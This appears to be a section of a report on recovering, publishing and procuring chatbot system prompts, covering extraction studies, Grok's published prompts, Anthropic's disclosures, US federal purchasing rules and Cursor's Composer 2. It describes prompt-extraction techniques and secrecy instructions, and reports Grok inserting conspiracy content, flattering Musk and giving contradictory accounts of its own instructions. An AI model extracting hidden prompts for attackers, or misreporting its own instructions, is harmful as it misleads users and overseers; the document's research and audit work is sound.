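Zheng and colleagues placed test prompts in four models, questioned each over several turns, and tracked how closely the answers agreed with each other and how similar they were to the test prompt. Agreement and similarity rose together, with a correlation of 0.94. This looks like the strongest result in the table, because it seems to show that agreement is a good stand-in for accuracy.

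The researchers built the test prompts from the identities and guidelines that JustAsk had earlier recovered from the same models. Each model had to reproduce a description close to one it had already given of itself. A model could have ignored the test prompt and still scored well, so high agreement in this experiment doesn't show that the text came from the prompt.

The experiment is weak evidence for a threshold of 0.7. Agreement was higher than accuracy, measured as similarity to the test prompt, in all 12 measurements the study lists. In the three cases where agreement was between 0.70 and 0.75, accuracy was only 0.58 to 0.65.

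A made-up detail that the model could not have guessed would have been a better test. Zheng and colleagues included fake keys and tokens in earlier versions of the experiment, but dropped them partly because real prompts rarely contain such things and partly because the secrets "proved impractical to extract". The second reason deserves more attention than the study gives it, because it means JustAsk had trouble extracting the kind of text that would have shown the model was reading its prompt.

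The researchers also note that 91% of the recovered prompts rank some instructions above others, as a published account of how developers train models would predict. This check has a similar weakness, since a model trained to follow such a ranking may describe it even if no prompt mentions it. The 91% figure also seems inconsistent with the detailed results, which mark a priority ranking for only 12 of the 41 models.

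Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that most of their extractions are descriptions, not verbatim text. They also note that their controlled test covered only four models, that they could only reach models available on OpenRouter, and that providers may have changed their prompts since January 2026. They conclude that companies should treat system prompts as effectively public. That is sensible advice for a company with secrets, since even a partial leak can do damage, but an auditor who wants to tell the public what a chatbot's instructions are needs a higher standard of evidence.

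### Models that named the wrong maker

The study shows that a model can be consistent and wrong. Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) named a company other than their developer as their maker, although all 11 had passed the agreement test. Five named OpenAI at least once, and others named Anthropic or DeepSeek.

When the researchers tried several techniques on these models, six never gave the right answer. Two were right some of the time, and three switched to the right answer once the researchers confronted them with information about the endpoint. Step3, from the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun under one technique, DeepSeek under three and OpenAI under another. Its agreement score was 0.770.

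The likely cause is training data. Developers often train on text written by other companies' models, and the new model learns the self-introductions that some of this text contains. According to *System Prompt Open*, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 sometimes began its answer with the known opening of GPT-4's system prompt before correcting itself. Some fine-tunes produced pieces of their base model's system prompt next to their own instructions.

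Recovered text can therefore be a real system prompt that belongs to a different product. A chatbot's statement about who made it is also weak evidence of which model is behind a wrapper, because the deployer may have chosen the name in the system prompt. Even without a system prompt, more than a quarter of the models in this sample gave a false answer.

### Longer prompts and filtered replies

JustAsk's targets were fairly exposed because the agent could read each model's full reply. Many commercial products have long system prompts and show users only part of the model's output. Li and colleagues tested the effect of both when they introduced ExtraHerO, an extraction method for such products.

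The researchers first ran a simple existing attack on 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest prompts described a persona in about 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The most complex came from real products, and some used more than 4,000 tokens to describe tools, procedures and safety rules. The recovered text became less accurate on all five measures as the prompts became longer and more structured.

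They then had the model write its reasoning, tool calls and a final answer, but passed on only the final answer. Accuracy fell again, as would be expected from their formula y = f(LLM(x | θ)) when f discards part of the reply.

Das and colleagues also concluded that short prompts are easier to recover than long ones. On GPT-4.1, however, the best technique recovered 80% of the longer prompts but only 41% of the prompts in one of the two shorter sets. Recovery probably also depends on how a particular model handles a particular kind of instruction.

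ExtraHerO starts from an outline of what system prompts usually contain, such as a role, a procedure, tools and an output format. It asks about one part at a time and uses each answer to plan the next question. If the answers start to look made up, it tries again from a different angle. It did better than the older methods on most measures, but it still missed much of the specific content. On chatbots, the recovered prompts averaged 75% overall similarity to the real ones but contained only 31% of the real prompts' key terms, such as tool names and operating rules. On SeeAct, an agent that operates websites, the figures were 78% and 4%.

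The gap widened when the prompt told the model to keep its instructions secret. Overall similarity fell from 81% to 73%, while the share of key terms fell from 50% to 15%. A reader who saw only the similarity scores would have thought the secrecy instruction made little difference.

Counting key terms also has a flaw, because it doesn't penalize invented instructions. One of the test prompts was for a warehouse bot that checks stock and, if fewer than ten units remain, forecasts demand and reorders if necessary. ExtraHerO recovered every key term, including the names of the three tools, and got the ten-unit limit right. But it added duties that the real prompt never mentioned, including supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. It still got a perfect score, because the measure only counts how many of the real terms appear in the recovered text.

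### How a reversed instruction gets a high score

Li and colleagues give a small example of how badly a similarity measure can fail. The real instruction tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. Version A keeps nearly all of that wording but tells the agent to refuse each step. Version B gives the original task in different words and in a tagged format.

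BLEU, a measure that researchers developed for grading machine translation, gives version A 59.11 out of 100 and version B 2.54. BLEU counts how many words in the new text also appear in the original, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are the four shares of matches, then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty for texts that are shorter than the original. Version A is longer, so B is 1.

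Version A has 31 words if punctuation marks count as words, and 24 of them match the original. So do 20 of its 30 pairs, 16 of its 29 runs of three and 12 of its 28 runs of four. That gives

100 × (24/31 × 20/30 × 16/29 × 12/28)^(1/4) ≈ 59.11

The seven words that don't match turn the instruction into a refusal, but BLEU gives them the same weight as any other seven words. Version B scores almost zero because it shares few words with the original, even though an agent that followed it would do the right job.

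Newer measures are not necessarily safer. BERTScore, which compares words by their vectors and so can match synonyms, gives version A 96.72 and version B 86.53. Li and colleagues prefer measures that compare whole sentences, as JustAsk's does, but they don't give sentence-level scores for this pair. Such measures may sometimes fail to detect a "not".

Word-matching is still useful. In the control experiment with the Llama model, direct extraction scored 31.0 on BLEU when the model had the instructions and 0.3 when it didn't, a much clearer separation than cosine similarity gave. BLEU detects copying well but is a poor test of whether two texts mean the same thing, and an auditor may need to know both. Somebody has to read the recovered text closely whatever its score, because "Offer the voucher before the refund" and "never offer the voucher before the refund" are opposite instructions in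 nearly the same words.

### What an auditor can infer

The value of a recovered line depends on how likely the chatbot would be to produce it without that instruction. In symbols, its strength as evidence is the ratio

P(text | instruction present) / P(text | instruction absent)

If the airline's bot replies that it must be polite and helpful, the base model would probably have said the same on its own, so the ratio is close to 1 and the auditor learns almost nothing about the airline. If the bot produces a rule about offering a $150 voucher before a $420 refund, the bottom of the fraction is tiny, so the rule was probably somewhere in the model's input, though it might have come from an attached policy file rather than the system prompt. The rule is much weaker evidence if the auditor's question mentioned vouchers.

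An auditor can estimate the denominator by asking a reference copy of the base model the same questions with no system prompt. The auditor should set aside anything this copy also produces. The rest is worth testing again in fresh conversations, with questions that don't mention the suspected rule.

The auditor should next test whether the chatbot follows the recovered rule. Li and colleagues do something similar when they give a model the recovered prompt and compare its answers with those of the original. For chatbots they used ten general questions, on topics such as the bot's role and how it would approach a task, none of which would reveal a voucher policy. An auditor of the airline should ask about cancelled flights and compare the live bot's answers with those of the reference copy, run both with and without the recovered line. If the reference copy recommended the refund without the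 line and the live bot kept recommending the voucher, that would support the recovered rule, although a fine-tune could produce the same behaviour.

Comparing the extracted prompt with a copy from outside the conversation is better still. Claude Code's prompt was in software on users' computers, and other deployers may publish their prompts or show them to an auditor in confidence. The auditor should record the date of each extraction, because a mismatch with a copy dated three months later may only mean that the deployer edited the prompt.

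None of this can establish that a recovered prompt is complete, so an auditor can report that a rule was probably present but should be very reluctant to report that one was absent. A failed extraction is no better evidence that a rule is absent. Das and colleagues recovered 99% of one set of prompts from a Llama model. When they added a filter that blocked replies containing the prompt's text, the success rate fell to 0.16%, even though the model's instructions had not changed.

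## Grok's published system prompts: what publication shows

A deployer can spare auditors much of the uncertainty of extracting its system prompt by publishing it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an embarrassing failure. xAI makes both the model and the chatbot, so Grok isn't a wrapper. Publication should therefore be more informative than usual, since xAI controls the whole configuration and could disclose all of it.

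### The incident of 14 May 2025

On X, the social network that xAI owns, people can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then added a monologue about white farmers. It also raised the subject when someone asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. The replies went on for a few hours.

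Grok gave contradictory answers when asked why it kept bringing up "white genocide". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in several replies Grok claimed to have instructions to treat the genocide as real. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok answered no when CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote the idea.

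xAI gave its own explanation on 16 May. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did this had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. xAI did not name the person or quote the instruction.

In the statement, which IT-Online quotes at length, xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It said it would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

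xAI had blamed an employee for a similar problem in February 2025. Users could read Grok's prompt at the time, and some found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that the company reversed the change once people complained.

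In February, users found the cause by reading the prompt that was running. The GitHub publication that xAI promised in May is a weaker safeguard and would probably not have exposed the May change. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and an employee who bypassed review to make an edit would be unlikely to publish it.

### What readers can do with a published prompt

Publication lets anyone check the prompt for instructions they object to. The German technology site heise online found in *Manipulation of the system prompt* that the first files xAI published were mostly technical directions, with no sign of political steering. This was unsurprising because xAI had already restored the earlier version of the prompt. The only public account of the offending instruction's wording came from Grok.

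GitHub also lets readers compare versions, because it stores each edit as a *commit*, a dated record of the lines that changed. The programmer Simon Willison, who follows system prompts on his blog, used these records in July 2025, after xAI released Grok 4. The new model sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler".

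xAI announced that it had changed the prompts to fix both problems, and Willison matched each fix to a commit. One added a line saying that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The other told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Someone who had saved Grok's earlier answers could now repeat the questions and see whether the new lines worked.

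Publication was most useful here, but the matching was easy because xAI had already described the problems and announced a fix. Outsiders did much worse a few days earlier, when they had to find a cause on their own. On 8 July, the reply bot posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Willison's best guess was that some lines in the published prompt were responsible, including one that told Grok it "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Press reports had pointed to the same line, but xAI then blamed different text.

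### Where the file and the running chatbot can differ

According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update late on 7 July accidentally put old instructions back into the bot's input, where they stayed for 16 hours. The company removed parts of the input to see whether the behaviour stopped (ablation) and identified three lines. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that this line did not appear in the history of the published prompts.

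For 16 hours, the public file omitted some of the instructions the bot was following. The published line was also similar enough to the one xAI blamed to make it a convincing but wrong guess at the cause. Only xAI could run the ablations, because outsiders had never seen the lines to remove.

An outsider can try to check a published prompt by extracting the running one. Zheng and colleagues found a similarity of 0.89 for Grok, which is some evidence that the two prompts were close when they ran their test. But publication can also make this check unreliable, because a chatbot with web search may find the public file and recite it. Willison raised this possibility about Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4. Heavy had refused one user's request for its prompt but had given another user text that looked like a system prompt. Willison could not tell whether that text was Heavy's own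 prompt or the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a search.

Publication can also be incomplete. Grok's website at one point exposed the prompts for its personas, which included a therapist and a romantic companion. According to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*, one persona had instructions to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as that a secret global cabal controls the world. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed the contents of xAI's repository in November 2025 and mentioned no persona prompts, so users apparently could not have learned from the repository why that persona promoted conspiracy theories.

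The repository did include the text that xAI adds to requests from other companies' software, which companies often leave out. OpenAI seems to add such text too. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right one, which the model could not have learned in training. It still gave the correct date when he supplied his own system prompt. If the airline had built its help bot on GPT-5 and published its full prompt, passengers would still not have had all the text the model received.

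Even an accurate and complete prompt doesn't show how much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from training. After the July incident, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). In a comment that Willison quotes, the software developer Ian Bicking argued that a small edit to the prompt would not push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, a prompt that is harmless with one model could be dangerous with another.

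The February incident had a similar aftermath. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer after xAI removed the offending line. It also reports that Grok still didn't repeat its old criticism in April tests, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected a fine-tune or an adjustment to the model's output. An ordinary model update could have had the same effect. When someone asked xAI to be open about such controls too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

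### How current the repository has been

A published prompt can also be out of date. If an employee changes the running prompt and nobody copies the change to GitHub, readers will be studying the wrong text. Willison suggested in July 2025 that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

xAI updated the prompts irregularly after that. In late October 2025, its GitHub page showed that they had last changed on 2 September and that 46 issues and 25 proposed edits were still open. xAI edited the prompts again in November. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the project's activity, showed that the last change was six months old as of 31 May 2026, so xAI seems to have published no changes in the first five months of that year. It may have resumed since then.

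The published prompts did little to explain two later incidents. In November 2025, Grok's reply bot on X began praising Musk absurdly and rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (2025) reports that xAI had updated the prompts on GitHub three days earlier. The additions banned "snarky one-liners" and told Grok not to base answers on Musk's beliefs. The second instruction, if it had any effect, should have made flattery less likely. Nothing in the text clearly accounted for the praise. When The Verge's reporter put the LeBron James question to Grok's private chatbot, it answered that James had the better physique, so the cause was probably specific to the bot on X.

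Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had provoked the replies with loaded questions. Such questions would not appear in a system prompt, and neither would a change to the model or to the posts the bot reads, so readers of the repository could not confirm or rule out his explanation.

The second incident was a scandal over sexualised images. By early January 2026 users were making nearly 6,700 requests an hour for sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images, according to Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, and several governments had opened investigations. SourcePulse's date implies that xAI committed nothing to the prompt repository that month. If the company tightened its rules, it did so through filters, image models or prompt changes that the public could not see on GitHub.

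In November 2026 two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the images, alleging that xAI built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). A lawsuit may reveal more than the repository did, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records.

### What Anthropic and other companies publish

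Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. Willison turned the archive into files with a GitHub-style history, which makes the edits easy to follow. In April 2026, according to a summary on daily.dev, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 gained a much longer section on child safety and new guidance to act instead of asking clarifying questions. A user who noticed that Claude had stopped asking questions could find a likely reason in the published prompt.

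The prompts can also show how a company tells its chatbot to discuss the company itself. US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to two models in June 2026. In the later prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the episode, links to its own statement, and tells Claude to give a fair account without personal opinions. Readers can judge whether that description is slanted.

However, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Chats with web search on use other, unpublished versions. The Future of Life Institute also cites a finding by Willison that the public text left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. The published updates don't apply to the API either, so a passenger could learn nothing from them about an airline bot built on Claude. Stating these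 limits at least keeps readers from mistaking the published prompt for the one used in every chat.

Few of xAI's competitors publish their system prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat products, but he left out xAI, which publishes Grok's.

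Companies are more open about coding agents, perhaps because part of the software runs on the customer's computer. OpenAI's Codex and Mistral's Vibe are open source, and their prompts are in the code. This allowed Willison to quote a Codex instruction never to talk about goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were relevant.

xAI, by then part of SpaceX, went further in July 2026 and released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build. As with the prompts in 2025, it did so after a scandal. Researchers had found that the program uploaded users' entire code projects to xAI's cloud storage, including 5.10 GiB in one test where the model needed only 192 KB. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that the main system prompt in the released code contained no secrecy instruction, but the prompt for its sub-agents, helpers that take on parts of a task, told them not to reveal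 theirs.

The upload code was still there too. According to Huxiu, a setting on xAI's servers had stopped the uploads, and the company could in theory reverse it without changing the program on anyone's computer. Even with about 840,000 lines of code to read, users had to trust xAI about that setting.

### Copying and misuse

xAI dealt with the risk of copying through a licence, the AGPL, which lets anyone reuse the prompts but requires people who distribute a modified version to share it on the same terms. A licence can't stop a competitor from reading the text and borrowing its ideas.

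Misuse is a more serious concern. When xAI published its fix for the surname problem, it also told pranksters that posts on the web could change how Grok described itself, though the meme had already made that obvious. Prompts that companies try to keep private often circulate anyway. The public collection *System Prompts Leaks* includes text from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok 4.2. Secrecy may therefore hide a prompt from ordinary users more effectively than from people determined to misuse it.

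This reply has limits, because an attacker may doubt that an extracted copy is accurate, and an official copy removes that doubt. A company could still publish its commercial and political instructions and show the sensitive safety rules only to a regulator. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers provides a way to do this by asking signatories to include the system prompt in the report they write on each model for the EU's AI Office.

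## US federal purchasing rules: system prompts as something a buyer may ask for

xAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to publish about their chatbots. A large customer can ask for more before it signs a contract, and since December 2025 US federal purchasing guidance has named system prompts among the things agencies may request. The guidance is about political bias, so it fits the airline's hidden voucher instruction only loosely. But it covers most of the same layers of a configuration, including whatever a reseller adds to another company's model.

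### The order and the memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

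System prompts are relevant to that last exception because a vendor can meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by disclosing "the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". Because these are alternatives, a vendor could hand over test results and keep the prompt private. The exception also depends on what the end user can see, but neither the order nor the later guidance requires an agency to show a disclosed prompt to the chatbot's users.

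The guidance is memorandum M-26-04, which Vought issued on 11 December 2025. It applies to language models that agencies buy, including models built into other software. It exempts national security systems, models under a free open-source licence, and tools that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. Vought still encourages agencies to apply the rules to national security systems.

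Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which had to give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date, so agencies could still have to buy only compliant models after the detailed list of what to ask vendors has lapsed.

### What agencies must request and what they may request

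Every request for bids on a language model must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to send feedback about outputs that break the principles

The system prompt is not on this list. The requirements are also easy to meet, since a general email inbox is enough for the feedback channel.

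An agency may ask for more if its planned use of the model calls for it, which Vought suggests may be true of public chatbots. It can then request the system-level prompts that guide the model's answers, particularly on questions where reliable information is incomplete or open to interpretation. It can also ask what kinds of output the filters restrict, how the vendor tested for bias and what it found, and whether anyone changed the model to comply with another country's regulations. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can ask what the vendor added, such as classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning or filters.

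These extra requests should be directly relevant to the two principles. An instruction to favour one party's account of an election clearly qualifies, while an instruction to promote a voucher is less clearly relevant. An official could argue that it makes the chatbot less truthful, but the memorandum doesn't mention advertising or commercial steering.

Vought also tells agencies to avoid, "where practicable", forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights (the internal parameters set during training), which leaves room for exceptions. This restriction matters little to an agency that wants to know about a system prompt, because the prompt is not in the weights. It matters more for a fine-tune, because the agency has to rely on the vendor's description of the extra training.

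Agencies should make the relevant requirements material to payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the system. But neither document explains how an agency should check that the prompt it received is the one the chatbot uses.

### A chatbot bought through a reseller

Suppose a federal benefits agency buys a chatbot to answer the public's questions about eligibility. The contractor that sold it wrote a system prompt and attached a policy handbook to another company's model, which runs on a third company's cloud servers.

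A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, named the roles of the companies in such a chain. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the developer makes the model, the operator hosts it, the integrator adapts it with system prompts, retrieved documents and guardrails, and the service provider delivers the finished product. In this example, the contractor is both integrator and service provider.

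| What the agency wants to know | Who can supply it | Position under M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|
| Use policy and model card | Developer | Agency must request it |
| Developer's own training choices and system-level prompts | Developer | Agency may request it |
| Contractor's system prompt, filters and fine-tuning | Contractor | Agency may request it |
| Contents of the attached handbook | Contractor, or the agency if it wrote the handbook | Not named |
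| Whether the cloud company is serving the named model | Cloud company | Not named |

When an agency buys through an intermediary, how much it can learn about the model depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. Vought tells agencies to "consider these nuances" but does not say what to do if a developer refuses. The agency would have to accept less information, press the contractor or choose another product.

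The minimum list is a poor fit for this purchase. Its most informative items describe the developer's model, so the contractor could forward them without revealing anything about its own work. If the contractor's system prompt told the chatbot to discourage people from appealing a denial of benefits, the model card could be accurate and still not disclose that instruction.

The contractor's own changes are only on the optional list, even though they should be the easiest part of the configuration to obtain, since the contractor wrote the system prompt itself. An agency with time for only one extra request should probably ask for these changes.

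Contractors have a better case when the developer has the facts. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, explains in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors only integrate or use models. GSA's draft would have made them certify within 30 days of winning a contract whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws or policies. The Coalition says developers typically don't share this information with customers further down the supply chain, and it asked GSA not to hold contractors liable when a developer refuses to cooperate.

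*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) adds that some AI providers have no contract with the government and may not know they are supporting federal work. Such a provider has little reason to answer an agency's questions. None of this prevents a contractor from disclosing a system prompt it wrote itself.

### How GSA turned the guidance into contract terms

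GSA's clause shows how one agency has tried to apply the guidance, but other agencies write their own purchasing policies. GSA published a first draft in March 2026, revised it in June and issued a final version at the end of September.

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went well beyond the memorandum's minimum list. It would have required contractors to supply, on request and under confidentiality protections, existing documents on how the system made decisions, its "operational parameters" and its known biases. GSA counted commercial considerations, advertising and endorsements as biases. An agency could have used that wording to ask about something like the airline's voucher instruction, which the memorandum barely covers.

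The draft also required systems that passed requests between models or looked things up before answering to record which model they chose and why, and to link to the material they used, with the relevant excerpts. The benefits agency could then have seen that a cheaper model had answered a question, or that one paragraph of the handbook had shaped the reply. The agency would still have had to trust the contractor's software to keep an accurate record.

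Both drafts treated system prompts "created for" the government as data that the government would own. The benefits agency would therefore have had a strong claim to any prompt the contractor wrote specially for it, but not to one from the contractor's existing product, because both drafts excluded intellectual property that predated the contract. The Coalition still feared that the ownership terms would cover contractors' general methods, including "general-purpose prompt engineering". The final clause protects material that existed before the contract or that contractors developed independently of it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A contractor that sells the same ready-made chatbot to many customers can probably treat its prompt as its own.

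The June draft was stricter about bias than the March draft. Pullin and colleagues report that it required contractors to "ensure" compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles, rather than only make "commercial efforts" to comply. It also listed ways ideological content could enter a chatbot, including system prompts, fine-tuning, the choice of training data and the documents a chatbot retrieves.

GSA's June draft identified prompts as a possible source of bias. According to Crowell & Moring, the draft also stated that contractors did not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. A contractor could therefore argue that its system prompt was a trade secret and withhold it.

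Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The complaints covered the Unbiased AI Principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, which stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments have mostly disappeared. Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively, which is a softer form of the truth-seeking principle. Ideological neutrality is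 no longer an explicit duty in the same way, though the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content".

A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safeguards or reduces truthfulness. This is useful because a prompt disclosed before the contract may soon be out of date. But the contractor will usually be the one who decides whether a change is serious enough to report. It might decide, for example, that one new line about appeals in the benefits chatbot's prompt doesn't count.

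The final clause also requires the prime contractor, the company that deals directly with the government, to use its "best efforts" to vet subcontractors. The contractor's evidence of compliance includes attestations from those subcontractors, which are company assurances and don't provide the technical evidence that hardware attestation does. The clause defines subcontractors as companies that handle government data, so a developer whose model the contractor downloads and runs itself would apparently have no duties under it.

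### Who checks the vendor's answers

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argues that M-26-04 lets vendors assess themselves. Agencies can rely on vendors' own benchmark scores, although companies can tune a model to do well on popular tests. Vought's earlier purchasing memorandum called for independent evaluation, but M-26-04 doesn't repeat the requirement for language models. The new memorandum also sets no minimum level of detail for model cards. According to Hickok, xAI first released Grok 4 without a system card, and the word "bias" doesn't appear in its later card for Grok 4.1.

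This criticism is strongest for test results, because a vendor can choose which tests to run and how to describe them. It applies less to a system prompt, which an official can read and judge without relying on the vendor's opinion. The official still has to trust that the text is complete and current, and Grok's published prompt was not during the July 2025 incident.

GSA's right to run its own tests partly addresses Hickok's objection. Under the March draft, the government could test the live system "as deployed and configured for government users", with benchmarks that it did not have to share. Such tests would give better evidence than a vendor's score for the bare model, because they would include the effects of the contractor's prompt, files and filters. The final clause keeps the government's right to run automated tests, but this helps only if agencies use it. Hickok quotes an earlier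 government statement that USAi, the government's shared AI platform, had no "guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers".

Existing contracts are another weakness. Agencies have to add the new terms to them only "to the extent practicable", or at the latest before using an option to extend. xAI signed an 18-month deal to supply Grok in September 2025. Without an earlier change, that contract could run on its old terms until about March 2027, nine months before the memorandum expires.

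Hickok's complaint that feedback about bad outputs goes to the vendor is only partly fair. Vendors must provide a feedback channel, but agencies must also have their own reporting process for staff. A member of the public who got a slanted answer from the benefits chatbot would not be guaranteed a way to report it.

Hickok also criticises Vought for not explicitly requiring vendors to reveal the outside datasets and tools used to build a model. The optional request about third-party modifications doesn't solve this, because it covers only what a reseller adds to a finished model.

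### What the public can demand

Consumer law gives ordinary users much less information than a federal buyer can request. Chatbot disclosure laws mostly deal with whether people know they are talking to a machine. Maine's 2025 law on chatbots in trade requires a business to tell consumers they are not dealing with a human when they might otherwise think they are. The airline could comply by having its bot introduce itself as an AI assistant, and the bot could then recommend the voucher without mentioning the instruction behind the recommendation.

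California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice for companion chatbots. Operators must also publish details of how they handle conversations about suicide, which reveals a small part of the chatbot's configuration. The law doesn't cover bots used only for customer service, so it would not apply to the airline. Many of the chatbot bills before US state legislatures in 2026 also focused on telling users they were talking to an AI.

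Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, is a more substantial exception. A chatbot that advertises a product during a conversation must identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or business relationship. Suppliers can gain a legal defence by meeting conditions that include keeping records of the foundation models and training data they used and filing their safety policy with the state. The advertising rule comes close to giving the airline's passenger what they needed, which was notice of the commercial purpose without the full prompt, but the law applies only to mental health chatbots.

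Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots to tell people they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It doesn't entitle people to see the system prompt or learn which company's model is answering. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on them, subject to protection for trade secrets. A reseller in Europe therefore has a legal right to some information that an American reseller may have to request without one.

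### Proposals that would go further

Hickok's organisation has called for public registries of the AI systems that agencies buy, impact assessments before purchase and independent evaluation of vendors' claims. A registry would at least identify the model and version behind a government chatbot, which the public often can't find out, but it might not include the system prompt. The Future of Life Institute pressures developers to publish their system prompts by tracking which of them do, but it cannot compel them to.

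A regulator could instead receive the configuration in confidence. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice already report this way, but their reports describe models, so they would not include what the airline added to someone else's model. To cover those additions, a filing rule would have to apply to deployers too.

Other researchers would give auditors access. The certificates Lin and colleagues propose would be less of a burden on deployers than the deeper access Casper and colleagues want. But they would cover only system prompts, so reviewers would miss anything the deployer had put into a fine-tune or an attached file.

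The main objection to all of these is that a configuration may contain trade secrets. The Coalition's members regard their prompt engineering and retrieval systems as valuable property. This is a good argument against publishing every prompt in full, but a weaker one against a short public notice of a prompt's purpose or a confidential review. The case against confidential review is especially weak because GSA's first draft would have barred the government from releasing contractors' confidential documents unless the law required it.

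If the prompt is kept confidential, users would have to trust a regulator or auditor to read it properly. The regulator or auditor would also need evidence that the chatbot is using the same prompt, which a filing alone can't provide.

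## Cursor's Composer 2: finding the base model under a fine-tune

In March 2026, ordinary customers of the coding tool Cursor learned which model was underneath its newest product from a label the company had apparently forgotten to hide. They had no arrangement like the one that lets a US agency ask a reseller what fine-tuning it has added to another company's model.

### How the base model came out

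Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, on 19 March. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the launch post gave prices and test scores and described the model as "frontier-level", but named no outside base model. It did attribute the improvement to continued pretraining, which means giving an existing model more of the broad training it began with. An attentive reader could therefore tell that Composer 2 was built on an older model, but not which one.

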